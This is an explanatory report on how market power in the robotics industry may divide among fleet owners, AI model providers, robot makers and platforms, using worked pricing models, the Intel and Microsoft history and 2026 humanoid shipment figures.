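# Market power in robotics: robot fleets, AI models and the firms that control both

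## What are the parts of a robot business, and what is market power over one of them?

Robotics is the industry that makes, programs and runs machines that can sense their surroundings and move in them with some independence. It includes the welding arms of car factories, wheeled warehouse carriers, surgical robots, self-steering tractors and humanoids, which are shaped like people so that they can work where people work. Some parts of the industry are old and large, and others have barely started. China produced 635,056 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026 (廖, 2026, *Renting robots, by the month*). Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker with machines at nine customer sites, had net sales of $1.8 million in all of 2025 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*).

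A working robot needs a body, someone who owns and runs it, and software that controls it. For decades one firm usually supplied both the body and the software. AI models that can control many kinds of machine have made it easier to supply the two separately, and separate firms now compete in each part of the business. Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above the competitive level, or to keep rivals out, for a sustained period. A firm with market power can keep earning more than a normal profit, which is roughly what firms without it earn.

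### One hour of robot work

Since July 2026, some San Francisco households have been able to hire a humanoid robot from the startup Tau Robotics to vacuum and wipe kitchen counters for $30 an hour. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, explained in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid, so a person operates the robot from a central location with help from AI. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that each robot costs $50,000 to make. At $30 an hour, a robot needs about 1,670 paid hours to cover that sum, before Tau pays for the operator, van and repairs. The service is a pilot open to 1,000 households, and would not make sense at these figures as a permanent business.

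The household deals with one seller and pays one price. Elsewhere, several firms together provide an hour of robot work, so it is easier to see what each one does.

The booking platform is the part of the business nearest the customer. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai launches nation's first open robot leasing platform* (2025) describes Qingtian Zu, a service that rents out humanoid robots by the day, mostly to wave, dance and shake hands at events. The daily rate also covers programming, human operators, transport and repairs. The platform does not need to own the robots. TechNode's *China launches first open robot leasing platform BOTSHARE in Shanghai* (2025), which uses the platform's English name, gives the platform's target for 2026 as more than ten robot makers, 200 leasing partners and 400,000 renters. The platform's chairman is also a partner at AgiBot, a robot maker, so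 the platform may turn out to be less than fully open. In a warehouse, the nearest equivalent is the dispatch software that assigns robots to fetch boxes.

A fleet owner is a firm that owns or leases many robots and puts them to work. Autobot Rentals, a Norwegian company that 廖 describes, buys service robots from Chinese manufacturers and rents them to hotels. It maps the building, connects the robot to the lifts and keeps it running. It also bears the risk that a better machine appears next year, which is a large part of what the hotel is paying to avoid. Fleet owners charge by the month, by the hour or by the item handled. FreightWaves' *Rent-a-robot concept delivers affordable automation to warehouse operators* explains that a fee per item can suit a high-volume warehouse. A fixed monthly fee works well for a customer whose volumes grow past the forecast, but it is a bad deal if half the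 robots stand idle half the time.

The next part of the business is the maker of the robot body, the physical machine with its motors, sensors and onboard computer. Makers earn their money mainly by selling and servicing these machines, and they buy most of their parts from suppliers that also serve carmakers and aircraft makers. VerWey (2026) finds in *Physical AI* that much of this parts trade is a commodity business with slim margins, though a few "hidden giants" in Japan and Germany dominate particular components.

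The model provider trains the AI model that turns sensor readings and instructions into movement. In principle, it earns a licence fee or charges for use. But Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco model provider, had no revenue yet when it was in talks at a valuation of about $20 billion in October 2026, according to Dina (2026), *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*.

The suppliers of chips and simulation tools are furthest from the customer. VerWey explains that a modern robot project uses a data centre to train the model, a small efficient processor on the robot to run it, and another large cluster to simulate the physical world so that the robot can practise there. Chip suppliers sell hardware by the unit. Simulation software is licensed, though older research tools such as Gazebo are free. Nvidia also publishes robot models at no charge. VerWey reads this as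 an attempt to spread the company's preferred software, much as its CUDA toolkit once helped to spread its graphics chips.

Someone still has to put these pieces together on the customer's premises, and Chinese trade writers have begun to call firms that do this "deployment companies". DoNews' *当“部署公司”出现，具身智能开始寻找“商业模型* treats deployment as a business model rather than another layer, in which a firm with any technical background can buy the hardware and the AI model from others, fit them to the customer's process and take responsibility for the result.

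### Making robots and owning them

Making robots and owning fleets of them are separate activities. Agility offers its humanoid, Digit, in two ways. Under "robots as a service", Agility is both maker and fleet owner. It keeps the robot and charges about $8,500 a month for the machine, its software and its maintenance. Agility Robotics (2026) announced that Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm signed a contract of this type in February 2026. A customer can instead buy the robot for about $200,000 and pay $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, in which case Agility is the maker but not the fleet owner.

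Making robots and owning a fleet need different resources. In *Agility Robotics*, a venture investor's reading of the company's stock-market filing, Sankar (2026) puts the cost of building one Digit robot at about $150,000. A sale recovers that cost on the first day, while a rental takes about 21 months, and renting out a thousand robots would mean building $150 million of hardware before the revenue arrives. So a good maker can be a weak fleet owner because it lacks finance, and a firm like Autobot Rentals can own a fleet without an engineering department.

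Prices are hard to compare across these arrangements because each covers a different bundle. The table converts them to dollars per hour, assuming that the robot works 40 hours a week, or about 173 hours a month, and that installation fees are spread over five years. It converts yuan prices at the exchange rate of the time.

| Robot and terms | Charge | Per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning humanoid, remote operator included | $30 an hour | $30 | CBS News |
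| Basic event humanoid, rented by the day | 3,000 yuan ($428) a day | $54 | Shanghai Municipal Government |
| Digit, Agility keeps the robot | $8,500 a month, $25,000 to install | $51 | Crowe |
| Digit, customer buys the robot | $200,000, $20,000 to install, $36,000 a year | $38 | Crowe |
| Household robot, rented by its maker | 3,000 yuan ($446) a month | under $3 | 廖 |

The household figure is low partly because no home keeps a robot busy for 40 hours a week, and partly because some makers rent cheaply to collect data from real homes. Sankar estimates that a warehouse worker costs $24 to $28 an hour, including taxes and benefits or an agency's margin, and that Digit's hourly cost falls to the same level at roughly 330 operating hours a month, or two shifts.

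### What a robot model is

Traditional industrial robots have control software too. An engineer moves the arm, or a simulation of it, through a series of positions. The controller stores these and replays them, calculating many times a second how hard each motor must push. Makers such as ABB, FANUC and KUKA supply proprietary programming tools for their own arms. A program of this kind contains nothing about what a box is. If the box is ten centimetres to the left of its expected position, the gripper misses it, unless the engineer has added a camera and a rule for that case. A customer who switches to another maker's arm generally has to pay for the programming again.

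A robot model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings, known as weights or parameters, come from training on examples rather than from an engineer's step-by-step instructions. It takes in camera images, the current position of the joints and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "fold the shirt", and puts out a short run of movement commands. The robot moves, new images arrive, and the cycle repeats. The model replaces the task program, but the maker's motor controller still runs beneath it.

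A model can be trained on recordings from many different robots. To use it on a new body, a developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from that body. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's π0.7 model learned to fold clothes on small, hobby-grade hardware and then folded them on two industrial arms. Its training had included those arms doing other tasks, but not folding. One laundry test by the model's own developer is weak evidence of generality, and VerWey judged in early 2026 that the best-performing robots still had hardware and software tuned to one job.

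When control software works only on one maker's arm, that maker is the natural company to sell it. Once a model can be adapted cheaply enough to other robots, a company that builds no robots can sell it to every robot maker, even if no model works on every robot without changes.

Physical Intelligence supplies its models in two ways. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a hosted service in which customers upload recordings, the company fine-tunes its latest model on its own computers, and the customers' robots use the fine-tuned model over a network. Its earlier models, π0 and π0.5, have open weights, meaning that the company published the trained parameters and others can run and adapt them. For example, Multiverse Computing shrank π0.5 by 60% so that it fits on a small robot computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, which was too little for the original. The smaller version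 also scored higher on a public benchmark, 30.8% against 20.5%, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports.

A firm can own a model without controlling the copy that runs a particular robot. Ownership is a matter of copyright, trade secrets and contract, while control depends on where the copy is stored and who can change it. The provider of a hosted model can replace it overnight and can end a customer's access by closing an account. (Physical Intelligence advertises rapid updating as a benefit, which it often will be.) If the customer has downloaded the weights, the provider may keep its copyright but cannot replace or shut off that copy. The robot goes on working when the provider raises its prices or goes bankrupt, though it misses later improvements. A body maker that owns no model can still block another firm's model if it controls how new software reaches the onboard computer.

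### Measuring market power

Economists usually express market power with the Lerner index, after Abba Lerner:

L = (P − MC) / P

P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Suppose a fleet owner charges $30 for an hour of cleaning, and one more hour costs it $24 in wages, travel, electricity and wear. The index is (30 − 24) / 30, or 0.2. If many equally good rivals competed for the work, they would undercut each other until the price reached $24 and the index fell to zero. If a firm sets its price to maximize profit, the index also equals one divided by the elasticity of the demand it faces, which is the percentage of sales it loses when it raises its price by 1%. For such a firm, an index of 0.2 means that it would lose 5% of its sales if it raised its price by 1%.

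The index is harder to interpret for a real product such as Agility's Digit. Agility projects that a rented robot will bring in $535,000 over five years and cost about $240,000 to build, install and service. That gives an index of 0.55, which suggests strong market power, even though the company made an operating loss of $140 million in 2025. The $535,000 is projected revenue, and marginal cost leaves out the research and engineering that Agility must pay for however many robots it ships. The index also depends on what counts as one more unit. For a robot already in the customer's warehouse, another month costs Agility only about $1,250 in service, so the index for that month is 0.85.

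The problem is worse for AI models. Another copy of a trained model costs almost nothing beyond the computing needed to run it, so nearly any positive licence fee yields an index close to one, even for a provider that never recovers its training costs. Comparing raw indices would therefore make model providers look powerful and body makers look weak, whether or not they are. Evidence of market power has to show that the margin exceeds what the firm needs to recover its fixed costs, and that it lasts.

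Market share is a tempting shortcut. Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan holds 80% of the market for the precision gears it makes, by VerWey's account. Whether that gives it power depends on what happens when it raises its price. Some buyers cut back, and some turn to other suppliers, and the whole loss falls on the leader. For a leader with share s facing smaller rivals that take the market price as given, the textbook result is

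L = s / (ε + (1 − s)η)

where ε is the percentage by which total demand falls when the price rises 1%, and η is the percentage by which the rivals expand their output. Take a share of 80% and an ε of 1.5. If rivals can hardly expand, with an η of 1, the index is 0.47. If they can expand fast, with an η of 20, it is 0.15. The share is identical in both cases. VerWey's evidence on components pulls both ways: costs in the segments with dominant suppliers remain stubbornly high, while Chinese parts makers such as Leaderdrive are winning customers at home.

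A small market share can also be misleading, because a firm may still have market power over servicing the robots it has sold. Agility has a tiny share of the robot market, but Sankar notes that no backup firm exists to service a proprietary humanoid, so a customer who has bought a Digit depends on Agility. Software and maintenance come to $180,000 over five years, nearly as much as the robot itself.

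Economists call the robot and its software complements because they are worth more together than apart. A higher price for one therefore lowers demand for the other. If Agility raised the yearly fee, it would sell fewer robots. This limits the fee for new buyers much more than for customers who have already paid for their robots.

Switching cost is what a customer loses or must spend to change supplier. Brightpick, a warehouse robot vendor, charges at least $70,000 up front for design, installation and connection to the customer's warehouse software, and the customer buys the shelving separately. If a site renting 20 robots at around $2,000 a month each left, it would lose up-front fees worth less than two months' rent and have to pay a rival to do the same work again. That would make switching inconvenient but probably wouldn't prevent it.

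A bottleneck is a part of the system that others need and cannot easily replace or bypass. A part can be scarce without being a bottleneck. VerWey lists planetary roller screws, which drive some humanoid joints, among the few parts that manufacturers cannot yet mass-produce. If a dozen firms are racing to make them, the shortage will raise prices for a while and then end. A better example of a bottleneck is the only company that can service a machine the customer already owns.

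### Who might end up with the power

Three answers are plausible.

Fleet owners could have market power because they hold the machines, sites and customer contracts, which a newcomer can match only slowly and with a great deal of capital, while the model inside the robot may be replaceable by a download. Model providers could have it because a single model can run on everyone's robots, costs little to copy and may improve with data from all of them, so the leading model could become too much better than its rivals for fleet owners to refuse it. Integrated firms, which control both the robots and the model, and platforms, which act as intermediaries between robots and customers, could have it because they can make the pieces work better together and can shut out a rival that supplies only one of them.

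## How do a fleet owner and a model provider divide the profit when each needs the other?

A numerical example makes the three answers easier to compare. Suppose customers in one city buy Q = 100 − P hours of robot work a day when an hour costs P dollars. Nobody buys at $100, and each $1 cut in the price sells one more hour a day. An hour costs the fleet owner $10 in electricity, wear and supervision. If we ignore computing, an hour of the robot model costs its provider nothing.

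A single firm that owns both the fleet and the model earns (P − 10)(100 − P) a day. Raising the price by a dollar brings in a dollar more on each of the 100 − P hours it still sells, but loses it one hour of sales, on which it made P − 10. Profit rises with the price until those two amounts are equal, at P = 55. The firm then sells 45 hours, earns $45 on each and makes $2,025 a day. Separate firms can at best match that total, whatever they agree.

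### Two monopolists and a double mark-up

Now give the fleet to one firm and the model to another, and let nobody else offer either. The fleet owner charges f for an hour and the model provider charges m, so the customer pays P = f + m. Each firm sets its own price and takes the other's as given. The fleet owner earns (f − 10)(100 − f − m), and its best price is

f = (110 − m) / 2

The model provider earns m(100 − f − m), and its best price is

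m = (100 − f) / 2

Putting the model provider's equation into the fleet owner's gives f = 30 + f/4, so f = 40 and m = 30. The customer pays $70 an hour and buys 30 hours a day. Each firm makes a profit of $30 an hour, or $900 a day. Together they make $1,800, which is $225 less than the single owner made, and the customer pays $15 more an hour, an excess called the double mark-up.

Neither firm would profit from cutting its price alone. If the model provider halved its fee to $15, the price to customers would fall to $55 and sales would rise to 45 hours, but the provider's profit would drop from $900 to $675 while the fleet owner's rose to $1,350. The firm that cuts its price takes the whole loss from charging less, while both firms gain from the extra sales.

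Linnemer (2022), in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, traces this idea to the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 considered one monopolist selling copper and another selling zinc to makers of brass. A year later the American engineer Charles Ellet found the same effect in canals and railways. He calculated that splitting a line between two companies would raise the toll by a third. The increase is the same in the robot example, where the amount customers pay above the $10 cost rises from $45 to $60. Salinger (2008), in *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*, considers this result possibly Cournot's most impressive contribution to competition policy, because it shows that a merger of two monopolists whose products are useless apart lowers prices, whereas mergers of rivals tend to raise them.

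Cournot also found that the two firms earn the same profit even if one has much higher costs. Each firm raises its price until the gain on the hours it still sells equals the loss from the hours it no longer sells. Both sell the same number of hours, and adding a dollar to either price reduces those hours by the same amount, so their margins must be equal. Casadesus-Masanell, Nalebuff and Yoffie (2007) conclude in *Competing Complements* that each firm therefore has too little reason to cut its costs. Suppose the fleet owner cuts its running cost from $10 to $4. It then charges $36, the model provider raises its fee to $32, and each firm makes $1,024. The model provider gains as much as the fleet owner, even though only the fleet owner cut its costs.

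The result also depends on the order in which the firms set prices. Cournot had them choose at the same time. Linnemer credits the economist Francis Edgeworth with the version in which one firm goes first. If the model provider sets its fee first, it knows that each extra dollar will make the fleet owner take 50 cents off its own price. The provider therefore charges $45, the fleet owner charges $32.50, and the customer pays $77.50. The provider makes $1,012.50 and the fleet owner $506.25. Going first raises the provider's profit by $112.50, but the fleet owner and customers together lose more than that. The customer would also pay $77.50 if a third monopolist, such as the only booking platform, added its own charge and all three firms set prices at once.

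### When one side has competitors

If many fleet owners offer equally good robots, they undercut one another until an hour of robot time costs $10. The only model provider then sells 90 − m hours if it charges m dollars an hour. It charges $45, sells 45 hours and makes $2,025, while the fleet owners only cover their costs.

In the reverse case, with one fleet and several equally good models, the fee for a model falls to zero. The fleet owner charges $55 and keeps the $2,025 profit. Two rivals are enough to produce either result if customers regard them as identical.

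| Who competes | Price of an hour | Hours sold | Fleet side makes | Model side makes | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, one firm owns both | $55 | 45 | $2,025 in all | | $1,012.50 |
| Nobody, two firms price at once | $70 | 30 | $900 | $900 | $450 |
| Nobody, model provider prices first | $77.50 | 22.5 | $506.25 | $1,012.50 | $253 |
| Fleets only | $55 | 45 | $0 | $2,025 | $1,012.50 |
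| Models only | $55 | 45 | $2,025 | $0 | $1,012.50 |
| Fleets and models | $10 | 90 | $0 | $0 | $4,050 |

Customers gain the difference between what the robot hours are worth to them and what they pay. This gain is the same under one integrated monopolist as under fierce competition among fleets that all rely on a single model, so having many struggling robot-rental firms in a city doesn't show that customers are getting a good price.

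Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues work out what happens when one side has a monopolist and the other has a good supplier and a worse one. In robot terms, suppose there are one fleet owner and two models, with no running costs, and every customer values an hour of work under the worse model at the same fraction of its value under the better one. If that fraction is 4/9 or less, the worse model has no effect, and the fleet owner and the better provider each charge a third of the most that any customer would pay.

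When the cheap model is more than 4/9 as good as the better one, no set of prices is stable. The fleet owner cuts its price so that some customers can afford the robot with the cheap model, and the better provider cuts its own price to win them back. Once the cheap model has no customers left, the fleet owner raises its price again. That removes the threat to the better provider, which raises its price too, and the fleet owner again has a reason to cut. The prices stay within a narrow range when the two models are close in quality. If the cheap model is 90% as good, the fleet owner charges about 45% of the top customer's value and the better provider only 5% to 5.5%, so the cheap model takes away most of the better provider's pricing power even if it hardly sells.

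This gives each side a motive to make the other side's product cheap. The model provider in the example makes $900 against a lone fleet owner and $2,025 against competing ones, so it would gain from helping new fleets to start, by lending them money or publishing designs. A fleet owner has the same interest in a second model. Nvidia's free robot models fit this pattern, since cheap models help to sell chips. The motive can also explain how competition between the two identical model providers in the table could last. Both charge zero and recover none of their training costs, so one of them should sooner or later give up unless somebody pays for the second model for reasons other than its licence fees.

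### Bargaining over a contract

A fleet owner and a model provider can avoid losing $225 a day to the double mark-up if the provider charges a lump sum for the model and nothing per hour. The fleet owner then sets the price a single owner would, $55, and the size of the lump sum determines how the two firms split the $2,025 profit. Linnemer notes, citing the economists Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, that price caps also work. If the fleet owner promises to charge no more than $32.50 and the provider no more than $22.50, each makes $1,012.50. The promises have to be enforceable, because either firm would make more by raising its price while the other kept to its cap.

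The size of the lump sum is a matter of bargaining. The standard tool is a formula by the mathematician John Nash: each side gets what it would have earned without a deal, plus half of the extra profit that the deal creates. With no alternative on either side, the $2,025 splits into two shares of $1,012.50. Now suppose an open-weight model would earn the fleet owner $1,000 a day. The deal creates an extra $1,025, and half of that is $512.50:

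Fleet owner: 1,000 + 512.50 = 1,512.50

Model provider: 0 + 512.50 = 512.50

The fleet owner gains $500 a day from the open model, even though it never runs it. The open model doesn't have to be very good to have this effect. It would earn the fleet owner $1,000 if customers valued its work at about 58% as much as the better model's. At 90%, the fleet owner could make $1,778 without the better model, and the bargain would leave the better model's provider with $124 a day.

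Nash derived the half-and-half rule from a list of properties that a reasonable settlement ought to have. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, gave it stronger support with a model in which two parties take turns making offers, under pressure from either impatience or the risk that the talks will collapse. The outcome approaches Nash's as that pressure becomes very small. The result comes with a condition about which alternative to put into the formula.

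The fleet owner gets $1,512.50 a day if it can earn $1,000 a day from the open model while the talks go on, or if the talks might break down by accident and leave it with the open model. If it can get the $1,000 only by walking away for good, say because its robots need a long refit before they can run anything else, each side gets $1,012.50. The provider knows that the fleet owner would not leave, because half of $2,025 is more than $1,000. The open model would then change the split only if it could earn the fleet owner more than $1,012.50 a day. The value of an alternative in a negotiation therefore depends a good deal on how quickly the robots can switch to it.

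Apple's iPod music player shows how such a bargain can turn out for a supplier that depends on one buyer. *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?*, by Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, describes PortalPlayer, a start-up that supplied the iPod's main chip. Apple's assemblers bought 93% of PortalPlayer's output in 2005, so the firm had almost nothing without a deal, whereas Apple could replace it at the next redesign, within about 18 months. PortalPlayer still earned an operating margin of 20.4% that year, perhaps because Apple wanted a fragile supplier to survive. In 2006 Apple began to design players without PortalPlayer's chips, and Nvidia bought what was left of the company.

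### Scarce robots and hold-up

So far the firms have had as many robots as they wanted. Suppose instead that the city has only enough robots for 20 hours of work a day. The price that sells exactly 20 hours is $80. Each hour brings in $70 more than it costs to run, for a total of $1,400 a day.

If several equally good models compete, fleet owners collect the whole $1,400. They compete too, but none has spare robots to undercut the others with. If only one model works, its provider can charge $70 an hour. That leaves fleet owners just enough to cover their $10 running cost, and they keep the robots working because they would earn no more by parking them. So a shortage of robots does not by itself guarantee that their owners get the profit.

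The provider can do this only to owners who have already bought their robots. Suppose the machines cost $40 for each hour they will work, or $800 a day for the whole fleet. Owners who receive $10 an hour never recover that cost, and they will not replace the robots when they wear out. Even an equal split can leave an owner with a loss. Suppose one fleet owner and one provider negotiate after the purchase, and neither has an alternative. They split $1,400 a day into $700 each, so the owner, having spent $800, is $100 a day worse off than if it had stayed out of the business. An owner that expects this buys no robots, and the two firms forgo a joint profit of $600 a day.

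Economists call this problem hold-up. Oliver Williamson explained it by how a purchase changes the buyer's position. A fleet owner may have several model providers to choose from before it commits, but once it has mapped, tested and tuned its robots for one of them, it faces a single seller. A long contract helps, since a fee fixed at $25 an hour for the robots' lifetime leaves the owner $900 a day and the provider $500. But the parties can't foresee everything. Their contract may fix the fee for today's model without usefully covering next year's model or an update that makes the robots slower.

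Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argued that when contracts have gaps of this kind, ownership settles who decides what the contract leaves open, and so how well each side can manage without the other. Suppose that the provider gives the fleet owner a copy of the model's weights to keep, and that this copy, without updates or support, would still earn $400 a day. The owner now gets that $400 plus half of the remaining $1,000, or $900, which covers the cost of the robots. The provider gets $500. That is less than the $700 it would get if the owner bought the robots without this protection, but an owner who foresaw that split would not buy them, and the provider would get nothing. However, a provider that keeps $500 has less reason to spend on training than one that keeps $700. On this theory, control should go to the side whose spending matters more, and with robots it is not obvious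 which side that is.

Chip buyers solved a similar problem by insisting on a second source. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues recount that computer makers used to require a chip designer to license its product to another manufacturer before they would use it, and that AMD started out largely as a second source for Intel's chips. Gawer and Henderson (2005), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, find that Intel also used its organization and procedures to commit itself not to take too much of the profit of firms that make products to go with its chips. Robot buyers could ask for a second source or a similar commitment, though a small hotel group has less leverage than the early computer makers had.

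### When the inventor is not the one who profits

The example takes the firms' positions as given. Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, asked how an inventor loses its position. The first factor is how easily others can copy the invention, which depends on legal protection and the nature of the technology. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, Teece's later restatement, adds that patents protect inventors less well in practice than in theory. The second factor is whether the industry has settled on a standard design, after which firms compete more on price. The third is who owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to make the invention useful to customers, such as factories, distribution or repair.

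If an invention is easy to copy and the complementary assets are scarce, the profit goes to the owners of the assets. In the robot example, copying moves the model provider from the row with one model to the row with several, which raises the fleet owner's profit from $900 to $2,025 without any improvement in the fleet. Owning a van that anyone can rent gives a firm no bargaining power over an inventor, though having a repair crew that knows a particular hospital's lifts and corridors might.

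Dedrick and colleagues used Teece's scheme to compare the iPod with notebook computers, which contain many of the same kinds of parts. Apple wrote the iPod's software itself, and its operating margin in 2005 was 11.8%. The notebook maker HP, which spent a similar share of its sales on research but bought its operating system from Microsoft and its processors from Intel, had a margin of 4.0%.

### Intel and Microsoft

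The personal computer is the best-documented test of this theory. IBM chose an open design for its PC, with an operating system from Microsoft and a processor from Intel, and other firms soon made machines that ran the same programs. By the late 1980s Microsoft and Intel, rather than IBM, controlled the parts that every maker needed. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues, including Yoffie, who was a director of Intel, report that the two companies earned more than $15 billion in net profit in 2004, while Dell, HP and IBM together made about $2.5 billion from PCs. The $15 billion includes profits from servers and office software, so it overstates the gap, but IBM lost close to $1 billion on PCs between 2001 and 2004.

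Dedrick and colleagues broke down the price of one HP notebook. The table multiplies each company's share of that price by its overall operating margin in 2005. The figures for Microsoft and Intel are upper limits, since other firms supplied some of the software and chips.

| Firm | Operating margin | Its sales per notebook | Implied operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 36.6% | up to $103 | up to $38 |
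| Intel | 31.1% | up to $231 | up to $72 |
| HP | 4.0% | $1,189 | $48 |
| Contract assembler | 2.4% | $26 | under $1 |

HP does not look much worse off than Microsoft and Intel per machine, though the $48 estimate may be inaccurate for a notebook because it uses the margin for the whole company, including printers. The larger difference is in the number of machines. HP earned a profit only on computers it sold itself, in competition with Dell, Lenovo and others, while Microsoft and Intel collected on most of the world's PCs. In 2007, more than 80% of PCs shipped with both Windows and an Intel processor. This matches the row of the table in which fleet owners compete and the model provider doesn't.

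Cournot's equal split is harder to check. Intel earned its profit when the computer was sold, while Microsoft went on earning from upgrades and Office software. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues therefore expect equal profits only over the whole life of each PC, which neither company reports. But their theory does explain why the two firms disagreed over prices. Because Microsoft expected later revenue from each new user, it wanted PCs to be cheap and kept the price of Windows low. Intel could respond by charging more for its chips, and so take part of Microsoft's future income in advance. Casadesus-Masanell and Yoffie (2007), in *Wintel*, found that the two had conflicts over pricing, the timing of new products and who gained most at each stage of a product's life, although many observers assumed that firms so dependent on each other would want the same things.

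Microsoft also tried to help AMD compete with Intel. In the mid-1990s Intel added 57 instructions, called MMX, to its processors to speed up sound and video, and it planned to spend about $250 million promoting them. They would have done little for most programs unless Microsoft adapted Windows, which took a single switch in the code. Microsoft agreed on condition that Intel license MMX to AMD free of charge, and Intel gave in. But Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues show that Microsoft can end up worse off with AMD in the market if AMD's chips are much worse than Intel's and Microsoft expects a lot of later revenue. Microsoft then prices Windows very low to reach AMD's customers, and Intel takes advantage by charging more.

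Intel did something similar with Centrino, a notebook package that included Wi-Fi. The economists Fontana and Greenstein found that its launch drove makers of separate Wi-Fi cards out of the market, and that makers of other complementary products released more of them than before.

*Intel And Microsoft* (Halfhill, 1995), an article in the magazine *BYTE*, reported that the basic design of the PC had not changed in a decade, partly because PC makers earned too little to pay for the research needed to change it. Intel and Microsoft did the work themselves. If a model provider left fleet owners with similarly low margins, it might have to start paying for better robots.

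A dominant position in computing could still be lost. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, studied thirty years of the industry and concluded that the important competition was between platforms (families of compatible products) rather than between firms. New platforms rarely attacked an established one directly. They served a new kind of customer first and competed with the established platform later, as the PC did when it spread from hobbyists and small offices to work that larger computers had done. Firms outside the two dominant positions could also do well. *Wintel and Beyond*, which used return-on-investment figures for the 1990s, found high performers in every segment of the electronics industry, and Dell made substantial profits from PCs while IBM was losing money on them.

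The comparison with PC makers fits makers of robot bodies better than it fits fleet owners. A PC maker sells a machine and has little to do with it afterwards. A fleet owner keeps the machine, knows the customer's building and has a contract to do the work, so replacing it takes more than buying another brand.

### What the example leaves out

Quality is fixed in the example, but in practice both sides can improve it. Suppose that a better model raises the most that any customer would pay from $100 to $106. With two separate monopolists, each firm's profit rises from $900 to $1,024, just as it did when the fleet owner cut its costs. If the improvement costs the provider $200 a day, it will not make it, because its own profit would rise by only $124 before that cost, although the two firms' combined profit would rise by $248.

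The example also assumes that demand is certain, and a fixed fee looks less attractive when it isn't. Suppose the fleet owner has agreed to pay a lump sum of $1,012.50 a day, and a bad year cuts demand to 70 − P. The best it can do is charge $40, sell 30 hours and make $900 before the fee, so it loses $112.50 a day. Under an hourly fee of $30, it would have charged $25 for the robot, sold 15 hours and kept $225, while the provider's income would have fallen to $450. An hourly fee brings back the double mark-up, but it also makes the provider bear part of the shortfall in a bad year. A small fleet owner with a bank loan might sensibly prefer it.

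The example also gives each firm a single contract, but real firms have many. A provider that licenses its model to one fleet owner for a lump sum can then license it to a competitor, which destroys the profit the first fleet owner paid for. The first fleet owner will therefore ask for exclusive rights or pay much less.

Finally, the example assumes that no new firms enter. A profit of $2,025 a day gives other firms a reason to buy robots or train models, and a stronger one if a shortage has pushed the price to $80. If models compete and robots cost $40 an hour to buy and $10 to run, fleet owners would keep adding robots until the price fell to $50, where they would earn only an ordinary return. How long that takes depends on how quickly factories can deliver robots and how quickly new owners can find sites and customers.

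## Does owning the robots give lasting power?

Factories are now delivering robots fast enough to give early evidence on whether owning them brings lasting power. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. More than 16,000 followed in the third quarter. Five Chinese makers shipped 85% of the third-quarter total, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026), which relays Counterpoint's figures.

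A share that large could indicate market power. A big maker can build more cheaply than a small one and may be the only source of repairs for the machines it has sold. A big fleet owner has different advantages, such as cheaper finance, its own depots and permits to operate.

### Counting humanoids

The shipment figures are rough. At least four organizations counted shipments for the first half of 2026. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports Smart Analytics Global's estimate, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports IDC's. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports a claim by a Chinese industry alliance.

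| Counted by | World total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,400 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000, Chinese makers only | – | – | – |

IDC counted fewer AgiBot and Unitree robots than Counterpoint did, but twice as many from all other makers. One likely reason is that there is no agreed definition of a humanoid. Galbot's S1, for example, has two arms on a wheeled base. 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), a summary of IDC's report, mentions small, cheap humanoids that families buy online for company or for teaching children. Counts that include such machines will be higher.

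Small makers are also hard to track. CNMRA cites the alliance's figure of more than 2,000 robots from Leju in 2025, while Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* lists Leju among makers that shipped 150 to 500 each. Many of the numbers come from the companies themselves. A robot can also leave the factory months before anyone uses it, especially if the maker sells through partners, as AgiBot does.

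Unitree's stock-market prospectus reports sales of 5,215 humanoids in 2025, which provides a check on outside estimates of the company's sales. In January, TechNode (2026) reported that the research firm Omdia had estimated 4,200. That was about a fifth too low, and by July Omdia had raised its figure to more than 5,000.

The analysts also disagree about how the robots are used. Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial work at more than 70% of shipments, while IDC found that 69% went to research and teaching, performances and government data-collection centres. These categories probably overlap, since a robot dancing in a shopping centre could count as commercial work in one report and as a performance in the other.

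### Shares that move this fast

Counterpoint's series avoids most of these problems because the same firm counts each time. In that series, AgiBot had about 31% of the market in 2025, 43% in the first half of 2026 and 28.8% in the third quarter.

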